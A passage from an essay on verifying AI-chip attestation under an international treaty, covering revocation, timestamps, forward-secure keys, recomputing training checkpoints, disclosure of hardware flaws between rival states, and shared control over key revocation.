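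The standard classes this entry as non-critical, so software that doesn't recognise it may ignore it. For web certificates, Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* says that an issuer should move the revocation date itself back if it finds that a key was compromised earlier than the list indicates. Mozilla explains that some software treats the revocation date as the date of the compromise, and acknowledges that backdating departs from the best practice in RFC 5280. Backdating also removes the evidence of when the issuer warned people. Inspectors accused of knowingly accepting a bad report would want that evidence, so a treaty's lists should keep both the original revocation date and the date of the compromise.

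The accuracy of an invalidity date depends on how well the issuer knows when the key was compromised. If nobody noticed the theft when it happened, the issuer can do little more than guess, and a state that wanted to invalidate an awkward report would have a reason to argue for an earlier date.

### Timestamps and logs

To get a trusted timestamp for a report, its holder sends the report's hash to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and sends the result back. RFC 3161 defines the format. The authority sees only the hash, so it doesn't learn what the report contains.

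A timestamp proves that the report existed by the stated time. With a nonce, it can also narrow down when the report was signed. If the inspectors send a nonce at 10:00 and the report has a timestamp of 10:01, somebody signed it within that minute. Timestamping rules out the fourth report in the table, because an honest authority would not put a February date on a hash it received in November. It doesn't help with the June report, because a timestamp doesn't show who used the key. A thief who had the key in June could have signed a false report then and obtained a genuine timestamp for it.

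The timestamping authority has its own key, and anyone who stole that key could backdate reports. RFC 3161 suggests getting timestamps from two different authorities, and rival states could each run one.

A log does the same job for a whole series of reports. It chains hashes together, as a TPM's record of loaded software does. If L1 is the hash of the first report, then

L2 = H(L1, report 2), L3 = H(L2, report 3), and so on.

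Once the inspectors have L3, the state can't change, remove or insert an earlier report without producing a different L3. The state could still keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. To prevent this, several parties can compare the latest value or all sign it before anyone relies on it.

States can use such a log without publishing its contents. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "warhead passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments covering the life of each warhead. A commitment is typically a hash of a record together with a random number, which prevents anyone from checking a guess at the record against the hash. Under the proposal, each side can challenge the other's past commitments. The owner can then reveal the record, and the challenger can check that it matches the commitment.

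An AI treaty could use the same method for attestation reports. Brotz's sensors also number their messages, so a missing message leaves a gap in the sequence. Similar numbering would make it hard for a state to leave an unfavorable report out of the log.

### Keys that change over time

A log has to start before the theft, but key-evolving signatures offer some protection even without one. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a key whose public half stays the same while the device replaces the secret half at regular intervals. Someone who steals the current secret half can't use it to sign for earlier periods.

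In their scheme, the device gets each new secret by squaring the old one modulo N, the product of two large primes. (A real key contains several such secrets.) Suppose N is 77 and the starting number is 2. The secrets for the first three periods are

2^2 = 4, 4^2 = 16, and 16^2 = 256, which leaves 25 when divided by 77.

Squaring once more gives 625, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, and 9 is the public number in every period. A thief who steals 25 in the third period can recover the previous secret only by finding a number whose square leaves a remainder of 25. That is easy with 77, but for a large N it is as hard as finding the two primes. The device must therefore destroy the primes at the start and erase each secret when it makes the next.

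Intel's and AMD's hash chains work in the opposite direction from Bellare and Miner's scheme. They let new firmware compute old keys, so a thief who gets the current secret can also sign reports for older versions, but one who gets only an older version's secret can't sign reports for newer versions. Bellare and Miner's scheme protects reports signed in periods before the theft. It doesn't protect later periods, because the thief can square the stolen key to compute later ones, so the device still needs a new key.

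The maker could instead certify a new key for every period, but *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) points out that it is difficult to register new public keys so often and keep them somewhere both public and trusted. In *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (2000), Abdalla and Reyzin significantly shortened the keys in Bellare and Miner's scheme, which would help on a small chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't seem to use forward-secure keys for attestation.

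The scheme would help against an outsider who broke into a server on a known date. It would be much weaker against a state that owned the chip from the beginning, because the state could steal the first secret and compute all the others. A faulty generator like Infineon's would also defeat it, since anyone who can factor N can compute earlier secrets from a later one. Erasing the old secrets is also hard, and EthSystems' design guide *Forward-Secure Signatures* warns that makers have shipped signing devices that failed to do it.

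### Valid when checked or valid when signed?

People who verify signatures also need a rule for certificates that have since expired or been revoked. One rule requires every certificate in the chain to be valid at the time of checking. This works for a web browser, which only has to confirm that it has reached the right site now, but it works badly for records. Certificates expire, so every report would eventually fail verification even if no key had been stolen. A revocation would also invalidate the sound February report along with the doubtful ones, and a state could invalidate all its past reports by having its own certificates revoked.

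The other rule requires the certificates to have been valid when the device signed. A stricter version applies this at each level, so the chip's certificate must have been valid when the chip signed the report, and the maker's intermediate certificate must have been valid when the maker signed the chip's certificate. Either way, the verifier needs reliable evidence of the signing date. The rule accepts the February report, but it also accepts the June one, which a thief might have signed, because nobody had yet revoked the certificate.

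EU law on electronic signatures, which covered Estonia's identity cards, requires the signer's certificate to have been valid at the time of signing. Estonian signing software adds a dated confirmation from the certificate authority to each signature. A contract signed in September 2017 therefore stayed valid after the state suspended the weak certificates that November, and Estonia does not seem to have cancelled earlier signatures as a group. Because of the confirmation, someone who computed a cardholder's key in December could not have backdated a signature to September, but someone who already had the key in September could have forged a signature then and got a genuine confirmation for it.

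Estonia's decision not to cancel almost three years of signatures makes sense for contracts, since most people agree that they signed them. Cancelling the signatures would have caused far more trouble than forgeries that nobody had found, and a person who denied signing something could presumably still go to court. Treaty inspectors would face the opposite situation, because the reports that matter most to them are the ones the other side wants to deny.

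### Exposing a key on purpose

A state that regrets an honest report can try to make it look forged. It could publish its own signing key, or announce that a spy has stolen it, and then argue that anyone could have signed the report. *Authentication of signatures using public key encryption* showed that an early protocol for signed messages failed if keys might be compromised, and that a reliable replacement needed a third party.

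*Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes seismic sensors for monitoring nuclear tests that digitally signed their data. Either side could have disowned a signed message by claiming that the official responsible for the key had defected. The sensor package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had them.

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed linking two or more authentication channels, each from a different party, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties work together, and no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data.

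Suppose the inspected state and the inspectors each put a signing module in the sensor, and every message carries both signatures. If the state publishes its key, the inspectors still know that the old messages are genuine, because nobody else has the inspectors' key. But the two signatures alone no longer prove this to anyone else, because the inspectors now have both keys and could have forged the messages. A third signing module from a neutral state would solve this, as would a timestamp from before the state published its key.

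Later monitoring systems spread trust in other ways. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that combines secret and public keys so that the inspected state can review and redact data and inspectors can still trust what remains. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a worldwide monitoring organisation in which several people had to request each station's certificate. Where an underground sensor could not produce a standard request, observers at the site collected its public key and vouched for it.

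The organisation also used several kinds of sensor, so that its evidence would still be credible if the signatures from a few sites failed. Similarly, the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban checks signatures and also compares each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2014).

### Would several signers work for AI chips?

Signed timestamps would work well against a state that wanted to disown its reports. The state could hand each report to a device from the inspectors and another from a neutral state, and both would sign and date it on arrival. If the state published its chip's key a year later, it could not claim that the inspectors had just used that key to forge the report. The treaty could also bar a state from disowning any report it had delivered itself, unless it had announced that its key was stolen before anyone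 questioned the report. This would be hard on a state that discovered a real theft late, but it would remove most of the benefit of exposing a key on purpose.

Forgery is harder to prevent. In a seismic sensor, every signing module can receive the same ground measurements. A signing device outside an AI chip receives only the report. If the state has already copied the chip's key, it can submit a false report and have two genuine signatures added to it. Those signatures would prove when the report arrived and who delivered it, but not that the chip did the reported work.

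To get the full benefit of Simmons's design, each party would need its own signing module inside the chip package, observing the computation independently. Nobody sells such a chip. The modules would also have to differ from each other, because one flaw could expose every key if they all used the same key generator or sent their secrets through the same memory. Network taps come closer to the seismic case because they would capture the data moving between chips, rather than just what the chips report about it.

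Comparing evidence from different sites would not help much either, because a training run in one data centre leaves no trace on the chips in another. Seismic monitoring differs in this respect, since several stations can detect the same explosion.

### Running the work again

For the doubtful reports, inspectors can check the work itself without relying on the signature. Baker and colleagues include this check in their layer of analog sensors. Chips that both sides have physically secured would repeat parts of the declared work and check that the results match.

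Developers normally save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training so that they can resume the run after a fault. The inspectors pick a checkpoint at random, load it, repeat the declared training steps with the same data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences can arise without cheating, since chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance, which could also let some cheating go undetected.

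More frequent checkpoints greatly reduce the amount of computation inspectors have to repeat. Suppose the state did something else during 5 per cent of the run. If checkpoints divide the run into 100 segments, inspectors have to repeat 45 of them to reduce the chance of missing every false segment to about 5 per cent. With 10,000 segments, they need to repeat only 59, or about 0.6 per cent of the run.

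The drawback of keeping checkpoints is the storage they require. To resume training properly, a checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A hundred checkpoints take up 1.2 petabytes, and 10,000 take up 120 petabytes.

The state also has to keep the training data in their original order, the code, the settings and the starting values of the random number generators. If any of these is missing, an honest run may fail to match. The inspectors need a hash of each checkpoint, taken when the state saved it. Otherwise the state could do a harmless run after the dispute began and present its checkpoints as the originals.

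A successful check shows that the declared steps lead to the declared model, but inspectors would still have to compare the total work with the power readings to check whether the chips did anything else. A state might also design its code or data to pass a partial repeat of those steps while hiding something, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this among the unsolved problems.

The stored checkpoints are sensitive because anyone who copies one has the model. War on the Rocks published a commentary arguing that every additional measure of assurance in AI verification may expose strategically valuable information. The state could reduce the risk by keeping the checkpoints in its own building, giving the inspectors only hashes, and moving the chosen segments to a computer cluster that both sides guard.

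The parties would have to agree in advance how long to keep everything needed to repeat the reported work. Infineon had supplied its faulty library for at least five years before the public learned of the flaw. If a treaty let states delete their checkpoints after one year, a flaw that stayed unknown for five years would leave inspectors with four years of doubtful reports and no way to repeat the work behind them.

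## Who should be told of a flaw when the verifying states are rivals?

Inspectors can't start rechecking doubtful reports until they learn of a flaw, and someone else will usually know first. With commercial chips, whoever finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately, and the maker decides who else to tell. This works fairly well when everyone told wants the chips repaired. Under a treaty, the inspected state could use the information to forge reports, and the inspecting state could use it to spy.

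### Ordinary disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, the finder reports the flaw to the maker, who prepares a patch. Under an embargo, neither publishes the details until customers have had time to install it. Google handled AMD's microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161, this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025), Google reported it on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the public heard on 3 February 2025. Customers had 48 days to install the fix before attackers could read about the flaw.

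An embargo carries the risk that an attacker will find the flaw before it is announced. Google's embargo lasted 131 days, from the report to AMD to the public announcement. Measured the same way, the MilanLaunchy embargo was about as long, and those for ROCA and Foreshadow were much longer.

| Attack | Maker told | Announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (Infineon) | 1 February 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 257 |
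| Foreshadow (Intel) | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | 223 |
| MilanLaunchy (AMD) | 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 126 |

**ROCA.** CRoCS's *Public disclosure* says the researchers agreed to wait eight months before disclosing the flaw publicly, and worked with Infineon and other affected companies from May. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw needed only a public key and enough computing power to exploit it. Estonia, whose citizens had hundreds of thousands of weak cards, heard from the researchers on 30 August, 210 days after Infineon did. They emailed RIA's general address, according to ERR News' *Ratas*.

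Estonia could have learned of the flaw earlier. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria had cancelled the certificates one provider issued before 9 June 2017 and had written to Estonia about it. RIA decided that the warning didn't concern Estonian cards. A representative of the card maker, Gemalto, later claimed to have told Estonia in June, but the Estonian agencies disputed this and called the information very vague. In ERR News' *Paper*, Infineon's representative says that informing Estonia was Gemalto's job, while Gemalto implies that it did not hear in February either. The news had to pass through both companies, and it is still unclear where it stopped. A treaty would need to specify who must tell whom and require the warning to list the affected chips.

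A second team found the Foreshadow flaw independently and reported it on 23 January 2018, 20 days after the first. If two academic teams could find it so close together, an intelligence agency could have found it too. Anyone who did could have forged reports from a machine they controlled, and Van Bulck and colleagues think the owner of an attacked machine would be unlikely to notice. Intel had released the microcode part of the fix earlier in 2018, according to eWEEK's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack* (2018), but the matching operating system updates came out only on the day of the announcement.

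Shen and Qin, who reported the MilanLaunchy and BadFuse attacks to AMD, work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. After they reported MilanLaunchy, AMD set the embargo to end on 24 February 2026, then asked to extend it to 12 May because the attack also affected some of its workstation processors. On 8 April, Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, which extracts the root seed. AMD replied on 29 April that it saw no need to act.

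The operator of a Milan server was in the best position to carry out either attack, and under a treaty that operator would be the inspected state. The flaw behind MilanLaunchy had been public since 2021, although without technical details, so another team could have worked out the attack at any time in the four years before Shen and Qin reported it. Nothing suggests that Shen and Qin did anything with their discovery except report and publish it. But if American inspectors had been relying on Milan chips in China, a Chinese state institute would have known how to forge the chips' reports before the inspectors knew it was possible. AMD's refusal also matters because a maker may have a defensible commercial reason to do nothing about a flaw that makes a treaty's records unreliable, so the maker shouldn't decide whether the parties hear of it.

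### Whom the maker tells first

Makers tend to disclose a flaw to the companies that can help fix it, some of which may be in a rival state. In June 2017, a researcher at Google found Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let programs read data they should not see. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, says that Intel told a small group of customers about the flaws before the news broke on 3 January 2018. The group included Lenovo and, according to one person familiar with the company, Alibaba. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the press, and the White House's top cybersecurity official wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) had not known either.

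Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, said it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations with Chinese companies, because it routinely monitored such conversations. He offered no direct evidence. Alibaba said any suggestion that it had shared the information was baseless, and Lenovo said a nondisclosure agreement covered the information. Researchers knew of no misuse. Intel said it had meant to tell the US government, but the news came out six days earlier than planned.

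Intel's choice made sense as a way to protect customers. A large cloud company needs time to prepare, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. But the choice put smaller companies at a disadvantage. The technology chief of Joyent, a cloud company that had no warning, complained that others had had a six-month head start.

Mark Silberstein, one of Foreshadow's discoverers, had a similar complaint. He wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that Intel had presumably told a few important companies during the embargo but had not kept the researchers informed. He asked whether Intel alone should make such decisions, and suggested something like a World Health Organization for hardware flaws to take charge of disclosure. He was thinking of the public interest in general, but the case for such a body is stronger under a treaty, because the maker will be subject to one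 side's laws. That side's government might learn of a flaw months before the other's, whether the maker tells it willingly, is ordered to, or reveals the flaw unknowingly.

### Reasons to keep a flaw secret

| Who finds the flaw | What they gain by keeping it | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | It can forge reports from its own chips | Inspectors find the flaw and reopen years of reports |
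| Inspecting state | It can read data on the other state's chips, or forge reports that incriminate it | The other state discovers the spying, or uses the flaw itself |
| Chip maker | It avoids repair costs and lost sales | Somebody else publishes, and customers learn that it knew |
| Outside researcher | They can sell the flaw to one of the states | Somebody else publishes first, and they lose the credit |

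The inspecting state may be tempted to keep a flaw secret. Foreshadow exposed everything in an enclave's memory, so a flaw of this kind could reveal a rival's models as well as its attestation keys. A state that knew of such a flaw could privately stop believing the rival's reports, continue to accept them in public, and go on reading the models. It would lose some of its ability to verify the treaty, but it might consider access to the models more valuable.

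Both states have more reason to report a flaw if they use the same chips. An American agency that kept quiet about a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU would leave American data centres exposed to anyone else who found it. If each state used only chips made at home, keeping quiet about a flaw in the rival's chips would not endanger its own data centres. The United States and China are currently between these two cases, since the United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China but allows some, such as NVIDIA's H200, under licence.

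The chance that somebody else finds the flaw also matters. If the other state has a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that it does so within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A state that wanted to forge reports for a decade could not count on the flaw staying secret, but one that needed only six months for a prohibited training run might well take the risk. No incentive to report will work on a state that needs so little time unless it expects to be caught in some other way.

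### Telling both sides at once

The simplest rule would require anyone who reports a flaw to the maker to report it to every treaty party at the same time. One objection is that this would show the inspected state how to forge attestation reports.

Splitting the notice in two would help. The first part would go to all the parties within a day or so and would name the affected chips and firmware, give the earliest date somebody could have used the flaw, and state whether it exposes keys. The second part would explain how to exploit the flaw, and would follow once there was a patch or at a fixed deadline.

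The parties should still assume that a capable state could work out the method from the first part. Bernstein and Lange needed about a week to rebuild the ROCA attack from the announcement and the detection tool. But the inspected state would gain little from the method, because the inspectors would have received the warning at the same time and would already doubt new reports from those chips.

Simultaneous notice gives less protection against spying. The inspecting state could attack unpatched chips in the days after the warning, and the inspected state could only move its most sensitive models to other machines or disconnect them. The inspected state would therefore probably want the first notice quickly, even if the finder had not yet confirmed every detail.

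Telling two governments about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, and a leak would also put ordinary customers at risk, because the same chips run in banks and hospitals. This is a good reason to keep the first notice short and to send the second as soon as the patch allows. Both governments should still be told, because leaving one out might give the other sole knowledge of the flaw.

### Sealed and dated commitments

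After a flaw becomes public, each side will want to know how long the other had known. A cryptographic commitment can settle part of this. The finder writes a description R of the flaw, chooses a long random number r, and computes

C = H(r, R)

where H is a hash function, and then gets a trusted timestamp for C. By revealing r and R later, the finder can prove that the description existed on that date.

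If R named only one of 50 parts of a chip and one of 200 firmware versions, then without the random number a rival could find R by trying all 10,000 combinations to see which one gave C.

A researcher could use a commitment to prove they found a flaw first without publishing it early. A state could use one to support a claim that it reported a flaw within the required time, for example by committing to a description of the flaw on the day its laboratory found it and sending the notice a day later. But a state could cheat by sealing 50 vague guesses, each blaming a different part of the chip, and later opening only the one that turned out to be right. The treaty could prevent this by counting a commitment only if the sealed description includes a working demonstration.

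The more serious limitation is that the absence of a commitment doesn't prove that a state was unaware of a flaw, because a state that intends to exploit one will not seal anything. A commitment can only prove that somebody knew.

Commitments would be more useful for makers, because a maker receives many of its reports from outsiders who keep copies. Suppose AMD had to seal its complete list of reported flaws every week. MilanLaunchy would have had to be on the list for the second week of January 2026, and BadFuse on the list for the second week of April. If either was missing when the parties later opened the lists, Shen and Qin's emails would reveal the omission. It would be harder to check that a list included flaws found by the maker's own staff, unless one of the staff was willing to talk.

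### A joint laboratory

The parties could also look for flaws together. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the declared stock. Experts from both states would attack them in a shared laboratory, working in pairs and recording every experiment in a common log. Both states would then learn of most discoveries at the same time.

Nuclear monitoring has partial precedents for handling equipment jointly. Anderson describes jointly sealed seismic sensors, and Crawford and Chadwick describe shared certificate requests. Neither side had to take the other's word about those steps, because its own people took part in them.

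AI chips would be much harder to examine than monitoring equipment, which has one purpose and which its makers can design for inspection from the start. A processor is a commercial product full of trade secrets, and a flaw in it endangers customers who have nothing to do with the treaty. Shen and Qin had to study the firmware to work out how AMD protected its root seed, because AMD had published nothing about it.

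Experience with AMD's firmware suggests that access to the code is worth pressing for. Shen and Qin recount that AMD and Google audited the secure processor's firmware together before the first release of SEV-SNP and found several vulnerabilities. In 2023 AMD published part of the code, and an outside researcher then found more vulnerabilities, some caused by typing errors. A company that opens its code to a large customer might also open it to a laboratory that two governments supervise, although it would probably want strict limits on what the experts could take away.

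No limit can stop an expert from noticing a flaw and telling only their own government. But the laboratory would still shorten the time that flaws stay secret. If it raised the other side's yearly chance of finding a given flaw from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance over three years would rise from 49 to 78 per cent. A state deciding whether to build a secret project on one flaw would have to take this higher chance of discovery into account.

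### A duty to report, with immunity

A treaty could require states, makers and researchers to report any flaw that exposes attestation keys, and protect them from penalties if they do. Makers understandably fear admitting fault. Estonia sued Gemalto over the 2017 flaw, and a company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers review every warning before releasing it. Researchers may fear prosecution for breaking into a chip, or for giving a rival government information that their own government considers secret.

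The immunity should cover finding the flaw and owning vulnerable chips, but not using the flaw. Otherwise, a state could forge reports for a year and then disclose the flaw shortly before it expected someone else to find it. The inspectors would still recheck old reports after a protected disclosure, and an honest state would have little to fear from this.

The deadline should run from the day anyone in the organisation can first demonstrate the flaw, because a maker allowed to wait for its own final assessment might take months to finish it. Outsiders also need a contact address that someone monitors at all hours, so that a warning doesn't land in a general inbox late in the evening, as the warning to Estonia did.

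Of these arrangements, simultaneous two-part notice seems the most valuable, because it removes most of the advantage of knowing first and doesn't require much trust. The duty to report would bring in reports of flaws that makers and researchers find. Neither measure would force a state's intelligence service to disclose a flaw it wanted to use. The joint laboratory is the only proposal that works against such a state, though it works slowly.

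### The US–China incident channel

The nearest thing to a notification system between AI rivals is the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Both governments announced an agreement within a week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The American statement promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", SI being the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese statement promises a channel for AI incidents.

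Progress since then has been hard to see. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) said the US was still going to propose a notification system. On 10 November, Bessent listed it among the things the two sides had agreed to set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were developing it.

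Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but did not put this in a written statement. By late November, there seemed to be no public evidence that the incident channel was operating and no published definition of an incident.

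The channel probably doesn't cover hardware flaws. EconoTimes describes it as covering serious incidents involving each country's models. Using a chip flaw to steal a model might count, but a flaw that nobody had yet exploited would not ordinarily be called an incident. The governments could widen the definition, but chips are among the most contested subjects between them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

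Even for incidents involving AI models, the governments may have little information to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries don't currently provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September sets no deadline for telling a regulator. The Chinese government has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies.

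A chip flaw would raise the same problem a step earlier, since the maker would have to tell its own government before that government could tell the other. The government would then have to decide whether to disclose a flaw that its intelligence service might want to keep secret. Requiring makers and researchers to notify both governments directly would avoid leaving that decision to one of them.

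## Who could revoke keys under a treaty?

Once the parties know that a key may have leaked, any verifier can decide for itself to stop trusting it. Inspectors don't need permission to ignore a chip's reports, and they can act on secret intelligence. Revoking the key for all parties, however, means adding it to a list that every verifier has agreed to obey, so it requires an authority that both rivals accept.

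Even in a treaty between two states, it may not be enough for the other side's inspectors to refuse a key's reports, because neutral states and other machines may also rely on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips in a cluster could check each other by asking for a certificate signed by the verifier. They also describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive the verifier's signed confirmation that they are complying. In either design, revoking a chip's key could stop the chip from doing useful work.

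### How both sides could abuse revocation

Suppose one state falsely claims that the keys in its rival's 10,000 newest chips have leaked. If those chips need valid keys to work together, revoking the keys stops the rival's largest training run. Even if the dispute were resolved in three weeks, the rival would lose 210,000 chip-days. If the chips keep running instead, the accuser can allege cheating because the rival can't account for 10,000 chips.

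A state that has forged reports would deny that the key had leaked, because the forgeries pass verification only while the key is valid. The inspecting state might also keep quiet about the leak if it was using the flaw that exposed the key to spy.

Governments could also pressure the chip's maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so China would have to plan for the possibility of Washington ordering one of them to revoke Chinese chips' certificates or to leave a stolen key valid. Such suspicion can last for decades without proof. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They expect some states to reject even a published chip design unless they helped create it.

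### The maker alone

Makers handle revocation today and can do it quickly. Intel revoked the certificates behind the TEE.fail bot in less than two weeks. The maker has the certifying key and usually understands the flaw best. But it also wants to keep its customers, and AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse.

A chip's maker also signs its firmware updates. This power matters more than the maker's revocation list, because a chip running malicious firmware can sign false reports with an uncompromised key. Baker and colleagues therefore want a secure way to revoke an untrusted designer's authority over updates. They suggest that it may be possible to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier.

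The proposal doesn't set out the steps for transferring control of the firmware to the verifier, but the maker would probably have to sign one last update that installed the verifier's public key and permanently blocked the maker's own. After that, the chip would run only firmware that the verifier had approved. This would solve the inspectors' problem, but a rival could then refuse to approve a repair that the inspected state needed.

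Baker and colleagues argue that a stolen key need not create a permanent weakness, because revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems. This is true of a firmware-signing key if the chip can record the revocation irreversibly. But it is too optimistic for a chip like AMD's Milan, because a revocation list can't restore the secrecy of a leaked root seed.

### A separate list for each state

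If each state keeps its own list of revoked keys, neither can switch off the other's chips. The states could start doing this immediately, because a verifier already chooses which attestation reports to accept.

The drawback is that there is no way to settle a dispute. If one state refuses 400 of its rival's chips and the rival admits a problem with 30, a neutral state has two lists that differ by 370 chips and no rule for choosing between them. The refusing state can also ignore every report that would clear its rival.

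A treaty can limit what inspectors may demand after rejecting a report, though it can't force them to believe one. For example, the treaty might let each side reject reports from up to 1 per cent of the declared chips each year without giving reasons, and have those chips checked in another way. For a stock of 10,000, that is 100 chips. To reject more, a side would have to produce evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar split for chips that need a licence to run. A few of the inspected state's own chips would grant the licences, and inspectors would monitor all communication with them. The inspectors would see every licence but could not veto any. The state would need to keep spare licensing chips in secure storage, because sabotage of the ones in use could stop all the chips that depend on them.

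### An international body

Aarne and Petrie think an international body would eventually have to approve a design for the security hardware, oversee its production and keep a register of chips and data centres. Revocation would fit well with these jobs, because the body's staff would know where each chip was supposed to be and could test a suspect one without waiting for two governments to arrange a visit.

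The body could also certify chips itself. A state whose keys have been revoked needs new certificates, and a government could forbid the chip maker to issue them. If the body had signed its own certificate for each declared chip, it could watch a chip generate a new key and then sign a certificate for that key. This would only work for chips that can generate new keys.

An international body would have a signing key too, and whoever controlled that key could revoke every chip in the treaty. The body's offices and equipment would also have to be in some country. It would therefore still have to divide control of the key among people who don't trust each other.

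### Shared control

One way to divide control is to split a single key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks a curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11)

and gives the five holders its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. Three points determine a curve of this type. The first three holders can compute 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, which is 7 modulo 11. The first two alone learn only that the key is 6 plus the third holder's number. That number could be anything from 0 to 10, so the key could be too.

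To sign this way, the holders have to combine their shares on one machine, which could then keep the whole key. It is safer to give each holder their own complete key and have verifiers count the signatures. Aarne and Petrie propose this for firmware updates, with each approving state's public key loaded into the device during assembly. The separate signatures also provide a record of who approved what.

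The number of signatures required determines who has power over revocation. Suppose two rivals each hold two of five signing keys, a neutral party holds the fifth, and each rival's two keyholders vote together.

| Signatures needed | Who can revoke | Who can block revocation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either rival | Nobody |
| 3 | Either rival with the neutral party, or both rivals | Nobody |
| 4 | Both rivals | Either rival |
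| 5 | All three parties | Any party |

The neutral party effectively decides every dispute between the rivals if revoking a key requires three signatures. It has little influence if four are required, because the rivals can then revoke a key together without it, and neither rival can do so with only the neutral party's help.

If a decision needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. For example, if three of five signatures are needed and two holders refuse, the other three can still sign.

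A higher threshold protects better against theft but worse against loss. If three of five signatures are enough, a rival with two keys needs to steal or buy only one more. If four are needed, it must get two more, but the system stops working when any two keys are missing. A state with two keys could then block every revocation by claiming to have lost them.

Adding neutral parties would make bribing one of them less useful. If each rival held two of seven keys and three neutral states held one each, a threshold of four would require a rival to persuade two of the neutral states. The rivals would first have to agree on which states were neutral.

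### Vetoes and expiry dates

Aarne and Petrie doubt that powerful states would accept being outvoted. A majority could, for instance, pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one state. Their basic design therefore requires every approver to sign each firmware update. If revocation also required every approver's signature, a state that had stolen the keys from its own chips could veto revoking them.

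Expiry dates can make keys lapse by default. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each update lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and the device locks if nobody renews or replaces the update. A treaty's certificates could also expire, so that a key would no longer be accepted unless enough holders signed for it again.

Requiring renewal instead of revocation need not change how many holders it takes to disable a key. If revoking a key takes four of five signatures, the equivalent rule is that renewing it takes two, because renewal then fails only when four holders refuse. But under renewal, a holder who is absent, ill or stalling has the same effect as one who refuses. If renewal needs all five signatures, any one holder can shut down either state's chips by doing nothing. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, since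 it could then refuse to renew everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend an update that is about to expire. If the group is too small, its members could secretly extend old firmware for their own use after agreeing to replace it. As a possible remedy, they propose keeping each approver's key in a protected device that adds a serial number to everything it signs, so that the approver can't secretly sign two conflicting decisions. They leave the details to further research. Numbered revocation lists would similarly make it harder to show one list to the inspectors and another to a neutral state.

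They also consider letting an expired device fall back to small computations instead of locking. A false revocation would then do less harm, because hospitals and universities could keep using their chips while large training runs stopped. However, they expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

### The internet's root key

People from many countries already share control of a key that computers around the world rely on, the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS). The DNS translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and signatures let systems that check them detect forged answers. The root key is at the top of the chain of signatures. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages the key through its IANA functions.

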